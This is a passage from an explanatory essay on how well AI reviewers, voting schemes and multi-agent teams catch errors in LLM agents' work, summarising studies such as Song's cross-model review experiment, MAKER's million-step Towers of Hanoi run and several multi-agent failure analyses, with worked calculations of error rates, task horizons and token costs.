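Song tried to separate the effect of a fresh session from that of a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function, were then added to each document, for a total of 150.

Claude and three outside models reviewed the documents under ten conditions. Each condition covered every document three times, for a total of 900 review sessions. A program compared the findings with the planted errors by location, wording and type.

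| Reviewer | What it saw | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and document | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Document | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Document | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude, new session | Document | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Document | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
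| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and document | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and document | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Claude, new session | Request and document | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, second review in same session | Whole conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

A single review found at most about 40% of the errors on average. Starting a new session made no clear difference: Claude's F1 was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the old one. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over Claude in a new session was not statistically significant. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Only the second review in the same session was significantly worse than a review in a new session, possibly because Claude was prompted to focus on parts it hadn't mentioned before.

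The main result concerns pairs of reviews, with an error counted as found if either review caught it.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice in the original session | 53 of 150 (35.3%) |
| Claude in two new sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 in two new sessions | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude in a new session and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

Replacing one of two new Claude sessions with GPT-5.4 raised recall by 14 points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 22. Much of this gain could be due to GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews together. On the 29 documents where the comparison was possible, one review from each model beat two GPT-5.4 reviews by only 4 points, with an interval from −2 to 10. So the experiment gives a good reason to add a strong reviewer, but only weak evidence that the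 reviewer should be a different model from the one already used.

Even the best pair, Claude and GPT-5.4, missed 65 errors, or 43%. If the two had found errors independently at their individual rates in that run, together they would have found 64% instead of 57%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share found only to 58.0%.

The outside models also raised false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge. An automatic classification put about 9% of their false alarms in this category, and most of those claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. Song suggests differences in training data as the cause. An older reviewer could easily object to software released after its training. The low precision in the table overstates how often the models were wrong, because the program also counted a finding as a false alarm if it identified a real fault that nobody had planted.

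#### How far to trust the result

Song is the study's only author, and its records have serious gaps. Song excluded one of the three runs in which Claude reviewed its own work in the original session, because 92% of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The other records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output, so nobody can verify them. Song discloses all this and describes these records as unverified. Song also left out fourteen sessions with outside models that failed.

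Claude's results also varied widely. Its three runs in new sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best run. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found more of the errors (44.7–56.7%) than pairs of Claude reviews (30.0–42.7%). Language may explain some of the difference. In the first run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 new-session reviews in English, but the program looked for Korean keywords and may have missed correct findings.

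A more basic problem is that Claude planted the errors itself, on instruction and in separate sessions. The strongest argument for an outside reviewer is that a model can't see mistakes that come from its own false beliefs. But Claude had to know these were errors to plant them. The experiment could therefore understate how much a different model would help catch the mistakes agents make naturally.

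Song's other tests are inconclusive. On 900 older, public responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2, replacing one of two same-model reviews with one by Claude 3 Opus changed recall by only half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. A small fact-checking test looked more favourable. It used 12 articles in which PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had identified a total of 43 errors. Over three reviews each, GPT-5.4 found 77% of them, Claude 56% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 51%. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 86%, but this took six reviews instead of three. Precision was at most 15.5%, so a person would have had to read at least six findings for each one that matched a known error.

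### Different kinds of judge with the same errors

Two reviewers built very differently can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, so it can't reason in writing before judging. All the judges scored work against rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as whether a medical answer recommends seeing a doctor or how good an essay's grammar is. The test covered 5,003 judgments for which human verdicts were available.

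The decision models were often about as accurate as the three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), which cost 16 to 357 times as much. The two kinds of model could be combined in a cascade, where a decision model judges every case and passes the ones it has low confidence in to a language model. A cascade can be more accurate than the language model alone only if the decision model correctly judges some of the cases it keeps that the language model would have gotten wrong.

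Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 of Jev's most confident errors and looked at how the three language models had judged the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the share was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated 95% of Jev's errors.

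As a result, cascades saved money but added little accuracy. Even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold for passing a case on, no cascade with the cheaper language models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. Voting among the judges did not clearly help either.

A second opinion was therefore least useful on errors that the first judge made with great confidence, where it would have mattered most. But many of these errors are debatable. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. A wrong verdict on an essay's quality is also much less clear-cut than a planted bug, which may be one reason why Song's reviewers differed more.

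The judges may also have lacked information that the human raters had. On a set of essays by language learners, the raters gave 36% of their scores at the top two levels, while neither Jev nor any of the three language models gave more than about 4%. The raters used the benchmark's own instructions, but the models received criteria that the researchers had rewritten. If the raters followed a convention that the rewritten criteria left out, every model would be too strict, and adding more models wouldn't help. Adding the missing convention to the criteria might help, but nobody tested that. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the Decider used the same criteria and matched the human scores on these essays 51.0% of the time, almost as often as the raters matched each other (51.4%).

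## Checks during a long task

The best pair of reviewers in Song's experiment found only 57% of the errors. During a long task, a check that good could still more than double the number of steps an agent can complete, if the agent fixes the errors the reviewer finds without damaging the rest of its work.

### How a check changes the length of task

Suppose an agent gets a share *e* of its steps wrong. A check catches a share *d* of these errors, and the agent successfully repairs a share *f* of those caught. The check also raises false alarms, and by acting on them the agent spoils a share *g* of its correct steps. The error rate after the check is

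*e*(1 − *df*) + (1 − *e*)*g*.

The first term is the errors that remain after the check, and the second is the errors that the check creates. The table shows the check's effect on an agent with an error rate of 1%.

| Errors caught | Repairs that work | Correct steps spoiled | Error rate after the check | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | None | 1% | 69 steps |
| 57% | All | None | 0.43% | 161 steps |
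| 57% | Half | None | 0.72% | 97 steps |
| 57% | All | 0.5% | 0.93% | 75 steps |
| 57% | Half | 0.5% | 1.21% | 57 steps |

These figures are only an illustration, because Song measured recall on errors planted in finished documents and nobody has measured all four rates on an agent's own steps. But they show how sensitive the result is to false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, and the agent responds by breaking one in ten of those, it breaks 0.5% of correct steps, which cancels nearly all the benefit.

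The check has no net benefit once *g* reaches *edf*/(1 − *e*). For this agent, if every repair works, that limit is about one correct step in 174. If the agent's error rate were 0.1%, the limit would be about one in 1,750, so a reviewer that helps this agent can harm a more accurate one.

### Every step or only the end

The timing of a review doesn't affect the chance of success if the reviewer has the same chance of finding each error whenever it looks and the agent can repair errors equally well at any time. In a task of 100 steps, the check that catches 57% of errors and raises no false alarms then increases the chance of success from 37% to 65%, whenever it runs.

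Early errors can cause later ones, so an agent that started from a wrong diagnosis may have to redo most of its work. A reviewer who waits until the end also has much more to read. But checking single steps won't find errors that are visible only in the finished work, such as two parts of a program that each work but don't fit together.

The timing of checks matters most when a check can only accept or reject, because a rejection sends the agent back to the last accepted point. If the check is always right and each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent needs an average of 1/0.99^*m* attempts to get through *m* steps between checks. The table gives the total work per step of the finished task.

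| Steps between checks | Work if checks are free | Work if a check costs as much as ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 steps | 11.1 steps |
| 10 | 1.1 steps | 2.2 steps |
| 25 | 1.3 steps | 1.8 steps |
| 100 | 2.7 steps | 3.0 steps |
| 1,000 | 23,000 steps | 23,000 steps |

It is best to check after every step if a check takes little compute, and at intervals if it takes a lot (about every 27 steps in this example). Checking only at the end of a 1,000-step task is impractical if every failure means starting again.

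### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result for frequent checks. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. In earlier research that the paper cites, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero.

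MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The call receives a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position. The software repeats each call until one answer has come back *k* more times than any other, then passes the position from that answer to the next call.

If there are only two candidate answers, each vote is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the right answer wins with probability

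1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

This is because swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer *k* ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The new sequence has *k* more wrong votes and *k* fewer right ones, so its probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times that of the original. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it is also the ratio of wrong verdicts to right ones.

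With *p* at 99%, raising the required lead by one makes errors about 99 times rarer.

| Required lead *k* | Wrong verdicts | 50% horizon | Success on the 20-disk puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 69 steps | About 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 6,800 steps | About 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 670,000 steps | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 67 million steps | 99% |

The number of votes needed rises far more slowly. Requiring a lead of three votes takes an average of about 3.1 votes per step, and a lead of four takes about 4.1. The lead required for a fixed chance of finishing the whole task grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

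For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and required a lead of three votes for each answer. The model's error rate was roughly one in a thousand on answers of normal length, but the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A model error rate of one in a thousand therefore doesn't in itself limit a system to about a thousand steps.

#### Why the steps have to be small and the errors independent

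Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one and software can tell when two answers match. A single move in the puzzle meets both conditions. If each call had to produce a long series of moves, two answers would rarely match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call. At 99% accuracy per step, it is multiplied by about 2.7 for 100 steps and 23,000 for 1,000.

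Blind spots also do much more harm in a long task than in a short one. If the model gave a wrong answer more often than the right one on just one step in a million, the system would have about a 35% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle, however large the required lead.

Before the full run, the researchers tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. This was encouraging but not conclusive, because a test of that size could easily miss double errors that occur on one step in 10,000, or about 100 steps in the full puzzle. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting, but the right answer won on every step.

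The experiment also tests only whether models can carry out a plan, because the prompt gave them the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle because a short conventional program can solve it perfectly, which let them estimate error rates on any step in advance. In a software repair, nobody knows the steps beforehand, and two correct edits may look quite different. A model would then have to judge whether answers match, and it could also make mistakes.

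The researchers began to address this with a version in which agents also vote on how to split up a problem, and they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) similarly proposes combining small steps with repeated votes for business software. Both approaches depend on finding steps that the model usually gets right.

### Teams of agents on less orderly tasks

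Most teams of agents split work into larger parts and communicate in ordinary language. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** several agents work alone, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** a lead agent hands out subtasks and checks the results.
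- **Decentralized:** the agents debate with each other.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the others, who can also exchange messages.

The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks and gave every design the same tools and instructions. The table shows the average success rates of the single agent and the best kind of team.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team |
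|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

Choosing the best of four designs after seeing the results makes the teams look better than they would be in practice. Always using a centralized team would have given an average of about 44% over the six sets, compared with 45.5% for a single agent.

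Teams did well on financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both steps took almost no work, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

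The study's best-known figures are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's record. When Kim, Gu and colleagues compared the shares of tasks that failed, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Teams that cross-checked each other's output made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. If a check removed the same share of errors from our agent with a 1% error rate, its horizon would rise from 69 to 89 steps. But fewer factual errors did not lead to more completed tasks on average, probably because coordination used up turns the agents needed for the work. Teams can also fail in ways a single agent can't, such as misreading a message or disagreeing about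 who does what. The rate of these coordination failures was 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

The researchers suggest that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, but this is at best a rough guide. In office work, a single agent scored 62.9% and decentralized teams still did better. In command-line work, the single agent was well below the threshold, yet centralized teams did worse than it did. The effect behind the rule was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks.

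Teams did not do much better when they combined different models. In 13 combinations tested on web research, centralized teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed decentralized teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member.

These results are weak evidence about very long tasks, since the single agent averaged only 7.2 turns. The models also date from 2025, and the software and command-line results come from just 20 tasks each. The study is better evidence that adding agents isn't enough, and that a team needs work it can divide.

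### What goes wrong when agents check each other

A team of agents can include a reviewer and still deliver faulty work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of runs by seven popular multi-agent systems, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design (such as unclear roles), misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of the work.

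Inadequate checking accounted for 23.5% of the failures. Reviewers often checked only something superficial, such as whether the code compiled. ChatDev is a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. When Cemri and colleagues added a step that checked its work against the overall goal, its task success rose by 15.6%. This supports checking the finished product even if agents have already checked its parts. Better reviewers might not prevent all the failures attributed to inadequate checking, because an agent must still be able to repair the faults they find.

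Later work attributes more failures to that second stage. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. Failures to correct errors or to reach a sound joint decision were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many problems appeared just after the agents first saw each other's answers. The study covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often such exchanges rescued a run. Its results suggest that *f*, the share of detected errors that agents repair, deserves as much attention as recall.

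A single agent may also need less help than these systems provide. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost.

### Handing the work to fresh agents

There is also a mathematical argument against splitting up long tasks. If an agent's hazard rate falls as it works, as Hamilton concluded, the rate is highest at the start, and every fresh agent begins at that high rate.

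Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a Weibull shape of 0.7, and the task takes 40 hours. A single agent doing the whole task succeeds 16% of the time. If ten fresh agents each do four hours of the work, each succeeds 69% of the time, but all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time.

The argument assumes that the hazard, the agent's chance of failing at each moment if it hasn't failed yet, falls within a single task. This is disputed, and Zhao showed that it can't be established from METR's data. Splitting the task makes no difference if the hazard is constant and helps if it rises.

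The argument also leaves out checks between the parts. Suppose a perfect check shows whether a piece of work is right, and a new agent repeats the work if it is wrong. The last two columns below show the average hours of work, measured in human time, needed to complete the 40-hour task once.

| Hazard during a task | Success, one agent | Success, ten fresh agents | Work with a check at the end | Work with a check after each part |
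|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (shape 0.7) | 16% | 2.6% | 249 h | 58 h |
| Constant (shape 1) | 6% | 6% | 640 h | 53 h |
| Rising (shape 1.5) | 0.4% | 17% | 10,240 h | 48 h |

With reliable checks, splitting the task saves a lot of work even if the hazard falls as the task goes on, because a failure means redoing four hours of work instead of 40. The argument against splitting is therefore correct only for chains of agents that nobody checks.

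The savings in the table are still optimistic because they assume that every new attempt has the same chance of success. When METR ran a task repeatedly, the runs usually all succeeded or all failed. If the agent can't do one of the ten parts, trying again won't help. A fresh agent also depends on the last one's notes, which can omit something important, just as a badly timed summary can.

### Tests and other checks without a model

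Many checks don't need a model. A compiler can reject invalid code, a test suite can run the program, and a few lines of code can confirm that the totals in a spreadsheet agree. In Serval's ledger experiment, software that kept the correct count prevented an error that the model never corrected by itself.

MAKER used both such checks and votes. Its software discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format and asked again. This helped because these faults tended to accompany bad reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and shorter ones about 0.1%. The researchers had earlier used a program that repaired badly formatted answers, but discarding them left fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

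A good test is valuable because it rarely raises false alarms. If a test catches only 30% of errors but never leads the agent to spoil correct work, our agent's horizon rises from 69 steps to 99. With a reviewer that caught 57% of errors but spoiled 0.5% of correct steps, it reached only 75. Adding that reviewer after the test would reduce the horizon to 87 steps, because the reviewer would have fewer errors to find but would raise about as many false alarms.

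One way to reduce false alarms is to have the reviewer demonstrate a fault before the agent changes anything, for example by writing a test that fails. OpenAI's reviewer raised fewer false alarms when it could run code, which suggests this would help. But the agent would then ignore some real problems that are hard to demonstrate, such as a design that will be difficult to maintain.

A program can pass every test without doing what the user wanted, because the tests may not cover it. If the same agent writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. Tests can also be wrong, for instance when they allow only one of several acceptable outputs. Model reviewers are most useful for checking what no available test can, but those judgments are also the hardest to verify.

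### The cost in tokens and time

The number of tokens a review uses depends mainly on how much the reviewer reads. The hypothetical agent from the first section starts with 10,000 tokens of input, adds 2,000 per step, and processes about 11 million over 100 steps. Different reviews would add the following token counts, excluding what the reviewer writes and any files it opens.

| Review | Additional tokens | Increase |
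|---|---|---|
| Once at the end, reading the full record | 0.2 million | 2% |
| After every step, reading only the task and that step | 1.2 million | 11% |
| After every step, reading the full record so far | 11 million | 100% |

Reading only the latest step is cheap, but the reviewer then can't notice that it contradicts something the agent did an hour ago.

Three votes per step would triple the agent's bill if every call included the whole history. MAKER avoids this by giving each call only the current position. At 12,000 tokens per call, 300 such calls would process 3.6 million tokens, a third of what the single agent uses. The difference in price would be smaller because cached input is cheaper. This approach works only if a short description contains everything the next step needs. The positions of disks on pegs can be described that briefly, but the state of a half-finished repair often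 can't.

Teams of agents that talk to each other are much less efficient than a single agent. In the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, decentralized teams took an average of 26 turns, centralized teams 28 and hybrid teams 44, compared with 7 for a single agent. For the same number of tokens, the single agent completed between 2.8 and 5 times as many tasks as these teams.

Token use per agent can make a large team look more efficient than it is. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as teams grew. For example, if eight agents each use half as many tokens as a single agent working alone, together they still use four times as many.

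How long a run takes depends more on whether the calls can run in parallel. MAKER made at least three calls for each of its million moves, but the votes on one move could run at the same time, so voting added little delay. A review can't start until the agent has produced something to check. If the agent also waits for the verdict, and a review takes as long as a step, checking every step makes the run take twice as long. The agent could keep working during the review, but it would have to undo any work that depended on a rejected step.
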